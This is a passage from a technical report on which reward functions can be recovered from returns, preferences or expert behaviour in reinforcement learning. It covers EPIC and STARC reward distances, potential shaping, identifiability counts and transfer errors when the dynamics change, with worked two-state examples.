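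Suppose the measured returns of the four deterministic policies are correct except for that of π01, which is measured as 3.3 instead of 3. The procedure with π01 as the base does not use the measurement for π10, and it predicts a return of 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 3.3 = −0.9 for π10, although the true return is 0. Least squares uses all four measurements.

| Policy | True return | Measured | One change at a time | Least squares |
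|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| π01 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.15 |
| π10 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.05 |
| π11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |

Least squares spreads the error over all four policies, so the predictions for π00 and π11 become slightly worse and the one for π10 much better. The comparison somewhat favours least squares, because it used a measurement of π10. Noisier returns should get less weight in the sum. With only the minimum number of policies, least squares fits the measurements exactly and predicts the same returns as the one-change procedure.

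Extra measurements do nothing about the free variables, so many rewards still tie for the best fit.

### Choosing one reward from the family

Any reward function in the family is sufficient for planning in the same environment. Someone who wants to print a single reward function, or compare two learned ones, needs a rule for choosing one from the family, and every such rule adds an assumption that the returns do not support.

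One common rule is to choose the reward with the smallest sum of squares, which many least-squares programs return by default. For the returns 1.5, 3, 0 and 3, this is (1.05, 0.15, −0.15, 1.95), which is close to the true reward, but only by luck. The rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 5, 2) from the start of the report have identical returns, so the rule gives (−0.1, 2.7, 2.3, 1.1) for both, which is close to the first and far from the second. Using this rule means assuming that large rewards are less plausible than small ones and that all entries matter equally. The result can also depend on how the actions are listed, because an action listed twice counts twice in the sum.

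Another rule fixes the potential, or equivalently the value function of the base policy. The recovered reward R̂ follows from assuming that the base policy has the same value from every starting state. This assumption is false in the example, where π01 earns 2 from state 0 and 4 from state 1. Someone who knows these values independently could insert them into the formula for the family instead.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss for the intended use. If the use depends only on returns in the same environment, every member of our family has zero loss. But suppose we want to know the reward for a single step, and know that all rewards in the example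 lie between −3 and 3. Given the returns, the reward for staying in state 0 could be anything from 0 to 2, so the best guess is 1, with an error of at most 1. The reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 could be anything from −3 to 3, so the best guess is 0, with an error of at most 3. Without bounds on the rewards, no guess would have a finite worst-case error.

When the output is a reward function, this worst-case choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the centre need not be one of the candidates.

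### Canonical forms in EPIC and STARC

A canonical form is a rule that turns equivalent rewards into the same representative. Researchers use canonical forms to measure how much two rewards differ, because comparing the rewards entry by entry would count harmless shaping as a difference.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

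C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ × m(s′) − m(s) − γ × m̄.

Here m(s) is the average reward in state s when the action and the next state are drawn at random from fixed distributions, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. The canonical form is R shaped with m as the potential, minus a constant. If someone shapes R with a potential Φ, m(s) falls by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so the canonical form stays the same. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the canonical forms of the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so it doesn't change the distance.

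With uniform distributions, the canonical form of the reward (1, 0, 0, 2) on the four possible transitions is (0.375, −0.375, −1.125, 1.125). The recovered reward (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5) has the same canonical form.

However, EPIC draws the next state without regard to the dynamics, so it also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions. If both rewards depend only on the state and action, their canonical forms differ on the four impossible transitions. The correlation between these forms over all eight transitions is about 0.78, which gives an EPIC distance of about 0.33, even though every policy has the same return under both rewards. The distance is not zero because EPIC removes potential shaping but not next-state redistribution.

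Gleave and colleagues chose this design because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible later. The design also lets EPIC work without knowledge of the dynamics. The drawback is that a learned reward can be badly wrong on transitions absent from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection and proposes DARD, a variant that samples next states from the actual dynamics. A follow-up, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), addresses cases in which only a few transitions have been observed.

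The choice of distributions also affects how errors spread. An error in the reward for a single transition changes every canonical entry that depends on that reward through m. Gleave and colleagues give an exact formula for the largest such change, which is 0.3125 times the original error with uniform distributions in the two-state environment. They recommend broad distributions, which prevent any single transition from having much influence.

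Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (the name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison) whose canonical forms remove both shaping and redistribution. Their simplest form takes any fixed policy, computes its value function V and replaces the reward by

(average of R over the possible next states) − V(s) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states).

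This is the policy's advantage function. The recovery procedure therefore computes a STARC canonical form directly from returns, and R̂ is that form plus a constant. The form is (0, 0, −3, 0) for π01 and (0.375, −0.375, −1.125, 1.125) for the uniform policy. The uniform policy's form is the same as EPIC's on the possible transitions, because a random action in this environment leads to a random state. Another option is to use the smallest representative, which the paper proves is unique when size is measured by any weighted sum of squares.

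A STARC distance between two rewards is the distance between their canonical forms after dividing each form by its size. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number therefore leaves the distance unchanged, since these operations change the returns but not their order. Computing the distance requires either the transition probabilities or a way to sample from them.

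EPIC and STARC both bound regret, the return an agent loses under one reward by choosing a policy using the other. EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward function, so it is useless when the reward is enormous but all policies have nearly the same return, for instance after a large next-state redistribution. STARC's bound is proportional to the gap between the best and worst returns. STARC also provides a lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some choice of policy would have high regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can provide a lower bound for all environments at once, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC can provide one because its distances are specific to one environment.

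To test the measures, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the advantage form with the uniform policy. These environments are small and artificial, and everything in them can be computed exactly. In a simulated robot arm task with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. They suspect this is because the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it. The estimates still ranked the pairs correctly, with clearly different rewards 1.26 to 1.71 apart.

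### Removing shaping from sets of uncertain rewards

Liu and colleagues use canonical forms to remove the shaping directions from a set of plausible rewards before training a policy against the worst one. They prove that this does not change any policy's worst-case return, provided that the average shaping potential at the start is zero.

Their toy example shows why this condition matters. An agent takes one of two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1, and both actions lead to the same next state. Only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects which action is better, so one possible representative of (r₁, r₂) is (r₁ − r₂, 0). If nothing else changed, this replacement would lower the worst-case return of always taking the first action from 0 to −1. With a zero potential at the start, the later rewards also change to make up for the difference.

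Their method chooses the reward with the smallest discrepancy as the representative, using the same measure of discrepancy that defines the uncertain set. They argue that this keeps the choice consistent with the set and avoids counting rewards outside the original set as plausible. For large problems, they use a neural network to learn which potential to subtract.

In a small grid-world experiment, an adversary searched for the worst reward while the agent learned. Moving in a shaping direction doesn't help the adversary, but its estimates came from a limited number of runs, and their noise pushed it in these directions anyway. This wasted a substantial part of its updates throughout training. Removing these directions led to a clearly higher worst-case return.

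They then tested the method on eight harder tasks, including simulated robots and two Atari games. Average returns rose by 9% to 108%, with five training runs per condition. These experiments had no adversary. For the kinds of uncertainty they used, the worst-case problem reduces to ordinary training with an extra term that favours randomness or closeness to a reference policy. Subtracting the shaping does not change that objective, so the gains must come from how easily PPO learns from the new reward. The grid experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed that such effects can be large and can help or hinder learning.

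A test on a walking robot also fits this reading. When Liu and colleagues gradually restored the shaping they had removed, the return under disturbed rewards fell from −188 to −260.

| Potential subtracted | Return of the walking robot |
|---|---|
| None | −260 ± 16 |
| Random | −226 ± 37 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −199 ± 9 |
| Smallest discrepancy | −188 ± 9 |

The intervals for the last two rows overlap, so there is little evidence that matching the representative to the uncertain set beats the simpler rule. The method also does not remove next-state redistribution or positive scaling. Its convergence proof relies on an assumption that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

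## How the count changes with what is known

Knowing the exact returns of all policies leaves |S| − 1 free variables in the reward. Knowing a few policies' values from each state separately can be enough to work out the entire reward, but only watching a perfectly optimal agent may not reduce the number of free variables at all. The counts below assume rewards R(s,a) in one environment with known dynamics, where every state is reachable and the data contain no errors.

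### Values from every state

If a policy takes action a in state s, the Bellman equation for its value there can be solved for the reward:

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V over the possible next states).

The value function of the policy that always takes action a determines R(s,a) in every state. The value functions of |A| such policies, one per action, therefore determine the whole reward. With ten states and four actions, four value functions are enough, whereas 31 returns still leave nine variables free.

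In the two-state environment with R = (1, 0, 0, 2), π00 has value 2 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. This gives R(0,0) = 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 and R(1,0) = 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. π11 has value 2 in state 0 and 4 in state 1, which gives R(0,1) = 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and R(1,1) = 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.

The value function of one known policy supplies |S| equations, one for the average reward in each state, and leaves |S|(|A| − 1) variables free. Skalse and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on partial identifiability that these equations are enough to determine the reward if it depends only on the state.

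A single Q-function contains more. For a known policy, V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions, and then

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (average of V over the possible next states).

For π01, Q is (2, 2, 1, 4) and V is (2, 4), so the rewards are again (2 − 1, 2 − 2, 1 − 1, 4 − 2) = (1, 0, 0, 2). For the optimal Q-function, we don't need to know the policy, because V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s.

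Advantages alone do not determine V, so they leave |S| variables free.

### Differences and rankings of returns

Suppose we know the differences in return between policies, but not the returns themselves. Each difference J(π′) − J(π) gives an equation for the reward with coefficients F(π′) − F(π). The visit counts fill a polytope with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, so there are |S|(|A| − 1) independent equations. They leave |S| free variables, one more than when the returns are known. The extra one comes from adding a constant to every reward, which changes all returns equally. The differences therefore determine the reward only up to potential shaping with any Φ.

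If we know only how all policies rank, including the stochastic ones, we can no longer determine the unit of reward, but we lose nothing else. The return is a linear function on the polytope of visit counts, and from the counts of the uniform policy we can move a little in any direction the flow equations allow and stay in the polytope. The ranking determines which of these directions raise the return and which leave it unchanged, and this fixes a linear function up to a positive factor and a constant. So if R′ ranks all policies as R does, their returns satisfy J′ = cJ + d with c > 0. The reward R′ − cR then gives every policy the same return d, so it is potential shaping.

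The rewards with the same ranking are therefore cR plus any shaping. They fill |S| + 1 dimensions, or |S| if R is trivial, because R is then itself shaping and rescaling it adds nothing new. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and colleagues leave the ranking of policies to future work, but explain that it matters because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so a learned reward should also rank the others correctly.

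For R = (1, 0, 0, 2), the return is 3 − 3y, where y is the count of moves from state 1 to state 0. The ranking shows only that the return rises as y falls. One angle is enough to describe this direction in the plane, so three of R's four dimensions remain free.

Without the stochastic policies, a ranking may exclude no dimensions. Under the reward (1, 0.5, 0, 2), the returns of π00, π01, π10 and π11 are 1.5, 3, 0.5 and 3.25. Any small enough change to the four rewards keeps these returns in the same order, so the ranking of the deterministic policies excludes no dimension. Suppose an agent follows π11 with probability 10/11 and π10 with probability 1/11. Its expected return is 3, the same as for π01, and some memoryless policy has the same visit counts. The tie shows that the return of π01 lies 10/11 of the way from the worst return to the best. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility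 in the same way, by asking which gamble a person considers as good as a guaranteed outcome.

### Returns of single trajectories

The return of a policy averages over many runs. The returns of the individual runs can reveal more.

Suppose two rewards give the same return to every possible trajectory that begins in a start state. If the agent reaches any state s in n steps and then continues, the complete returns are equal, so γⁿ times the difference in return from s onwards must cancel the difference that built up before s. That earlier difference does not depend on what the agent does after s, so the difference from s onwards is the same for every continuation. It therefore depends only on s, and the two rewards differ by shaping with this difference as the potential. If s is a start state, nothing came before it, so its potential is zero.

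With this argument, Skalse and colleagues prove that trajectory returns determine the reward up to shaping with a potential that is zero in every start state. For policy returns, the potential only has to be zero on average over the start distribution. In the two-state environment, the agent can start in either state, so when trajectory returns are known, both potentials must be zero and no variable is free. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, −3, 3, 3) give every policy the same return, but an agent that stays in state 0 forever gets a return of 2 under the first and 0 under the second.

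When every action has only one possible outcome, trajectory returns leave one free variable for each state where the agent cannot start. If there is only one start state, the number of free variables is |S| − 1, the same as for policy returns.

Random transitions reduce the number of free variables further. On a single run, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which depends on where the agent lands, but a reward R(s,a) cannot depend on that. So the potential must be equal in all states that the same action can lead to. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the agent always starts in state 0 and its attempts to move to state 1 fail a quarter of the time. Then both states have potential zero, and the trajectories determine the reward completely, while the policy returns still leave one variable free.

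For rewards R(s,a,s′), single runs also make next-state redistribution visible, because its effects cancel only in the average over runs.

### Comparisons between trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to give each one a number. A common model assumes that they prefer the first trajectory with probability

e^(βG₁) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The logarithm of the odds is β(G₁ − G₂). If β is known and the labeller judges each pair often enough, these comparisons reveal the exact differences between trajectory returns. Compared with the returns themselves, they leave one more variable free, the constant reward.

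With β = 1 and R = (1, 0, 0, 2), the labeller prefers staying in state 1 forever (a return of 4) to staying in state 0 (a return of 2) about 88% of the time. A perfect labeller would always prefer state 1, whether the difference in return was 2 or 200. Skalse and colleagues stress that noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, although this depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

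If the labeller can also compare short pieces of trajectories, these comparisons fully determine the reward function. The odds of preferring a single step to doing nothing are e^(βR), so they directly determine that step's reward, R.

The information that perfect comparisons of short pieces provide depends on the environment. Suppose one state has two actions with rewards 1 and 1.5, and γ = 0.5. Taking the first action twice is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as taking the second once, and this tie determines the ratio of the rewards. But if two states each lead straight to a final state with no further reward, the comparisons show only which of the two has the larger reward. This is not enough for planning under uncertainty. If we know only that 3 is better than 2, and 2 is better than nothing, we can't tell whether a certain 2 is better than a 50% chance of 3.

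### A noisily optimal expert

Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the expert maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and λ is called the temperature. At a high temperature the expert chooses almost at random, and as λ approaches zero it almost always takes the best action. Its choice probabilities are

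π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ),

where Q and V include the future entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms and replacing Q by R plus the discounted average of V gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the possible next states).

If λ is known, only V is missing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. For any V, the formula gives a reward with that value function and this expert policy. The policy therefore leaves |S| free variables. Counting dimensions gives the same answer, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers.

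Suppose an expert with λ = 1 in the two-state environment stays in its current state with probability 0.8, whichever state it is in. Choosing V = (0, 0) gives the reward (−0.22, −1.61, −1.61, −0.22), under which staying has a higher reward than moving. Choosing V = (2, −2) gives (0.78, 1.39, −4.61, −1.22). Under this reward, moving from state 0 to state 1 has a higher reward than staying in state 0, but the expert still usually stays because state 1 has a much lower value. Both rewards produce the same behavior, so observing the expert for longer would not show which one is correct.

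Cao and colleagues observe that many methods settle this question implicitly by assuming that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. This amounts to choosing a constant V, so the expert acts as if it cared only about the immediate reward.

Another common model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, whose choice probabilities are proportional to exp(A(s,a)/λ), where A is the advantage under optimal play. This expert evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, while the entropy-maximising expert accounts for its own future randomness. The same behaviour can therefore imply different rewards under the two models. But Skalse and colleagues prove that both models determine the reward only up to potential shaping and, for rewards R(s,a,s′), next-state redistribution.

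If the temperature is unknown, λ is free as well. The compatible rewards then have |S| + 1 dimensions, unless the expert chooses uniformly at random. They are exactly the rewards cR plus shaping, so an expert with an unknown temperature reveals as much as the ranking of all policies.

All this information comes from the expert making mistakes less often when they lose more reward. An expert that made mistakes at a fixed rate, however much reward they lost, would reveal only which actions are optimal. Rare actions are also hard to measure. If the expert takes an action once in 1,000 visits to a state, we need about 100,000 visits to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%. Real people also rarely make mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes, a limitation that Skalse and colleagues acknowledge for all their results.

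### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, for example when they infer workers' preferences from the jobs they accept. In these models, each action has a bonus or penalty, called a shock, that changes from step to step. The agent sees the shocks and takes the action that is best once they are included. The choices look random to the researcher, who cannot see the shocks.

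A standard assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that an action is best once the shocks are included is then proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, this model and the entropy model with λ = 1 have the same Q-function and the same choice probabilities for every reward. We therefore cannot determine from data on states and actions whether an agent values randomness or responds to hidden shocks. A nonzero mean only shifts all Q-values by the same constant.

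Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that the choice probabilities determine the reward only up to a potential, and that Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for the entropy model. Magnac and Thesmar also showed how to remove the |S| free variables by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state.

If the anchor action in state s is b(s), with reward 0, the formula for R becomes an equation for V:

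V(s) = γ × (average of V over the possible next states after b(s)) − λ log π(b(s)|s).

There is one such equation per state, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. The other rewards follow from V.

For the expert that stays with probability 0.8, if staying earns 0 in both states, the equations give V = (0.45, 0.45) and the reward (0, −1.39, −1.39, 0). If action 0 earns 0 in both states instead, they give V = (0.45, 1.83) and the reward (0, −2.08, 0, 0.69). Both rewards fit the expert exactly. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it excludes no behaviour. But the reward values can be taken literally only if the anchor action really earns the assumed reward.

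### A perfectly optimal expert

An expert that never makes a mistake shows only which actions are best. If each state has a unique optimal action, a reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour exactly when every other action has a negative advantage. Advantages change continuously with the reward, so a small enough change to the reward in any direction keeps these advantages negative. The compatible rewards therefore fill a region with the full |S||A| dimensions.

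The reward (1, 0.5, 0, 2) makes π11 the unique optimal policy. Solving the Bellman equations for π11 shows that it is the unique optimal policy exactly when

R(0,0) < 0.5 R(0,1) + 0.5 R(1,1)

R(1,0) + 0.5 R(0,1) < 1.5 R(1,1).

For this reward, the left sides are 1 and 0.25, and the right sides are 1.25 and 3. We could change each of the four rewards by up to 0.1 in either direction, independently of the others, without violating either inequality.

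We can also construct all the compatible rewards. Choose any V, give the optimal actions an advantage of zero and all others any negative advantage, and set

R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the possible next states).

This gives |S| free numbers for V and one for each action that isn't optimal. If we know that several actions in a state are optimal, each one beyond the first removes one dimension. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 2), both actions are optimal in state 0, which requires R(0,0) = 0.5 R(0,1) + 0.5 R(1,1) and leaves three dimensions. If all actions are optimal everywhere, only shaping remains. Skalse and colleagues (2023) call the reward changes counted here optimality-preserving transformations and prove that they are exactly the changes left free when all optimal actions are known.

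The theorem assumes that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. Without this assumption, an action the expert never takes might still be optimal, and any behaviour would be consistent with a reward of zero everywhere. A reward that gives 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else also always fits.

### Ordering data sources by ambiguity

To compare data sources, Skalse and colleagues call one source no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data in the first also produce the same data in the second. For rewards R(s,a), each item in the following list is strictly less ambiguous than the next, at least when there are several states and each has a unique optimal action:

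- a Q-function
- the returns of all policies
- the differences between these returns
- the ranking of all policies
- the set of optimal policies.

One exception is an environment with a single state and two actions. It has only two strict rankings, so the ranking reveals the same information as the optimal policy. A noisily optimal expert of known temperature reveals as much as the differences between returns, because we can compute either from the other.

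The same comparison shows whether a source is sufficient for a given use. Predicting exact returns requires the returns themselves or a less ambiguous source. Any source in the list is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment.

Some sources cannot be ranked against each other, even when they leave the same number of variables free. In the two-state environment, the returns of all policies leave the direction (−1, −3, 3, 1) free, while noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave (1, 1, 1, 1) free. Each source fixes the direction that the other leaves free, so together they determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity. In their example, which uses rewards R(s,a,s′), redistribution does not change Q-functions, and some forms of shaping do not change trajectory returns.

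Data from a second environment can also remove free variables, but within one environment most common data sources leave the potential undetermined. To determine the reward further, researchers have to assume something about its form.

### Restricting the form of the reward

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, only the shaping directions that those features can express stay free. With ten states and four actions, the returns give 31 independent equations. Up to 31 randomly chosen features would therefore usually leave no free variables, while 35 would usually leave four.

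In the two-state environment, suppose the reward is p for staying and q for moving in either state. The family (p, q, q, p) contains no nonzero multiple of (−1, −3, 3, 1), so the returns determine p and q. The policy of the expert that stays with probability 0.8 determines only the difference p − q = log 4 ≈ 1.39, because adding the same constant to p and q leaves that policy unchanged. The assumption can also be false, as it is for the true reward (1, 0, 0, 2). The returns reveal this, because π00 and π11 have different returns under the true reward but equal returns under every reward in the family.

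**Rewards that depend on the state alone.** A noisily optimal expert's behaviour leaves one more variable free here than the policy returns do, because it does not determine the constant. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which only the constant is free, and a test of whether any state-only reward fits the behaviour. The expert that usually stays in both states fails this test. Each action leads to the same state from either starting state, so if rewards depended only on the state, the expert would choose action 0 equally often in both.

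Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, is designed to separate the reward from the potential during training. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to become the reward and h the potential. But Kang shows that, in a deterministic environment, once the learner behaves like the expert and the classifier has converged, the score equals log π(a|s), which is already known from the expert's choices. Separating g from h requires a reward that depends only on the state, and conditions on the transitions.

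If the reward stays the same at every step and the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches, which gives information about V. Suppose the two-state task lasts two steps, with λ = 1, no reward after the end and the reward (1, 0, 0, 2). In state 0, the expert stays with probability 73% at the last step but only 64% at the first, when being in state 1 is still useful. The log-odds of staying differ by 0.41 between the two steps, which is γ times the difference between the two states' values at the last step. This difference determines the reward up to a constant.

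Cao and colleagues prove when this works in general. The agent must be able to end up in any state just before the deadline, and different action sequences must produce |S| linearly independent vectors of expected state visits. Suppose transitions are deterministic, the agent can stay in its start state, and every other state is at most d steps from there. Then any deadline of at least d + 1 steps is enough.

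**Few changes over time.** If the reward may differ at every step, the behaviour of a noisily optimal expert leaves one free variable per state and step, or 50 for ten states and five steps. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding the reward that is consistent with the behaviour and changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It extends each interval for as long as some constant reward explains the behaviour, then starts a new one.

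This greedy method finds the smallest possible number of changes because shaping can adapt a constant reward to whatever values the later intervals imply. The paper's proof adjusts only the last reward of the interval, which would make the reward vary within the interval, but adding the same shaping term at every step fixes this. More than one reward may have the smallest number of changes, since the changes may be able to happen at different times.

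**Low rank.** Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few unknown features, with weights that change over time. If we write the rewards for each step as a column, the number of features is the rank of the resulting matrix. With ten states, four actions and five steps, an arbitrary matrix takes 200 numbers to specify, but 86 are enough for a matrix of rank two. Finding the lowest rank is difficult in general, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier convex problem instead. Even choosing the lowest rank can leave more than one possible reward. If one of the features is a constant reward, adding a different constant at each step doesn't change the rank or the expert's behaviour.

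**Few nonzero rewards.** The reward (1, 0, 0, 2) has more zeros than any other reward with the same returns, so preferring sparse rewards would find it. For the returns 1, 1, 5 and 3 from the start of the report, the same preference leaves four candidates with one zero each, including (0, 3, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 5, 2).

### The counts side by side

In the table, n is the number of states, m the number of actions and k the number of possible start states. The rows about trajectories assume that the outcome of every action is certain, and the rows about rankings and unknown temperatures assume a non-trivial reward. The two-state environment has four unknown rewards, and the environment with ten states and four actions has 40.

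| Data | What stays free | Free dimensions | Two states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the m constant-action policies from every state | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One Q-function of a known policy | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns of single trajectories | Shaping with potential zero in every start state | n − k | 0 | 0 to 9 |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, β known | The same, plus a constant reward | n − k + 1 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
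| Returns of all policies | Shaping with average potential zero | n − 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Differences between returns | All shaping | n | 2 | 10 |
| Noisily optimal expert, temperature known | All shaping | n | 2 | 10 |
| Ranking of all policies | All shaping and positive scaling | n + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Noisily optimal expert, temperature unknown | All shaping and positive scaling | n + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Value function of one known policy | Rewards whose average under the policy is zero in each state | n(m − 1) | 2 | 30 |
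| Unique optimal action in each state | Any small enough change | nm | 4 | 40 |

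## Using the recovered reward in a changed environment

In the environment where the returns were measured, every reward in the recovered family leads to the same plans. This remains true under a new start distribution, because shaping then changes all returns by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies. The free variables begin to matter when the transition probabilities or the discount change, and people often want a reward function in order to predict what happens after such a change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their decisions when a government changes its policy, so patterns in their past decisions are a poor guide to what they will do next. A forecaster who knew their actual rewards could work out the new decisions.

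### Two ways to write the same shaping

Neither the transition form of shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), nor the telescoping argument depends on the transition probabilities. If a designer adds this term to a reward, the shaped reward will therefore still rank policies correctly in any other environment with the same discount.

Skalse and Abate prove a kind of converse. If, for each start state, two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from that state identically, they differ only by transition-form shaping and positive scaling. Ranking policies identically in every environment is a slightly weaker requirement. Suppose one reward is 1 when a certain action in a certain state leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 when it moves the agent to another state. A second reward swaps these two values, and both rewards are 0 everywhere else. In any given environment, a policy's return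 under either reward is the visit count of that state-action pair times a fixed positive number. The two rewards therefore rank policies identically in all environments, although no shaping or scaling turns one into the other.

A reward recovered from returns is not in transition form. It has one number per state-action pair, and that number already contains an average of Φ over the next states under the old transition probabilities, T1:

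R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T1(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Now let the transition probabilities change to T2. Harmless shaping in the new environment would contain the average under T2, so we add and subtract that average:

R′(s,a) = [R(s,a) + γ Σ T2(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ Σ (T1(s′|s,a) − T2(s′|s,a))Φ(s′).

The bracket is the true reward with ordinary shaping for the new environment. The last term is the transfer error, which is zero for every state-action pair whose transitions stayed the same. For other pairs, it is γ times the drop in the average potential of the next state.

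### A move that stops working

In the two-state environment with true reward (1, 0, 0, 2), the reward (2, 3, −3, 1) gives every policy the same return as the true reward does. It differs from the true reward by shaping with Φ = (−2, 2). Suppose that action 1 in state 0 now leaves the agent in state 0 instead of moving it to state 1. Only this state-action pair has new transitions, and its transfer error is 0.5 × (Φ(1) − Φ(0)) = 0.5 × 4 = 2.

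Both actions in state 0 now have the same outcome, so the better action is the one with the higher reward. The recovered reward is 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 0, while the true reward is 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 0. An agent that optimizes the recovered reward therefore takes action 1 forever. Starting from state 0, it expects a return of 6 but gets 0, when it could have had 2.

| Policy | True return in the new environment | Return under (2, 3, −3, 1) |
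|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| π01 | 3 | 3 |
| π10 | 0 | 3 |
| π11 | 2 | 4 |

The two policies that never use the changed move keep their correct returns. The returns of the other two are off by the transfer error times each policy's visit count for that move, which is 1.5 for π10 and 1 for π11.

With the same potential in transition form, the agent would have received 0 + 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1 for the failed move, because the term would have used the state the agent actually reached. Staying with action 0 would have earned 2, so the agent would have chosen correctly. But rewriting the recovered reward in this form requires knowing Φ, and anyone who knew Φ could subtract its contribution to get the true reward.

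Whether the agent chooses correctly depends on which member of the family it received. With Φ = (c, −c), the reward in state 0 is 1 − 0.5c for action 0 and −1.5c for action 1, so the agent chooses the wrong action whenever c is below −1. The reward (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5), which the one-change procedure produced from π01, has c = −1 and leaves the agent indifferent between the two actions. The member with the smallest sum of squares has c = −0.1, and an agent using it happens to choose correctly. If (2, 3, −3, 1) were the true reward, that member would still have the smallest sum of squares, but the agent's choice would be wrong, so using a canonical form can't solve this problem.

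### Small changes in the dynamics

For a fixed potential, a small change in the transitions causes only a small error. If the move from state 0 fails with probability p instead of always, the transfer error for (2, 3, −3, 1) is 2p. Any p above 0 still makes the agent prefer the wrong action, because the two actions in state 0 were equally good under the true reward before the change. The loss in return is small, though. At p = 0.1, an agent in state 0 that keeps trying to move gets a return of about 1.89 instead of 2.

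However, the returns put no limit on the potential. Φ = (−60, 60) gives the reward (31, 90, −90, −28), under which every policy in the original environment also has the same return as under (1, 0, 0, 2). When the move fails 10% of the time, this reward's transfer error is 6 per attempt. The best policy under it is then π10, which tries to leave whichever state it is in. The true return of π10 is 0, the lowest possible, while the best policy under the true reward gets 3.

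If all four rewards are known to lie between −3 and 3, then c lies between −2 and 2, and the transfer error is at most 2p in absolute value.

### A change of discount

If the discount changes from γ1 to γ2 as well, the same calculation gives a transfer error of

Σ (γ1 T1(s′|s,a) − γ2 T2(s′|s,a))Φ(s′).

This is usually nonzero even when the transitions stay the same. The transition form does not help here, because each transition has an error of (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′).

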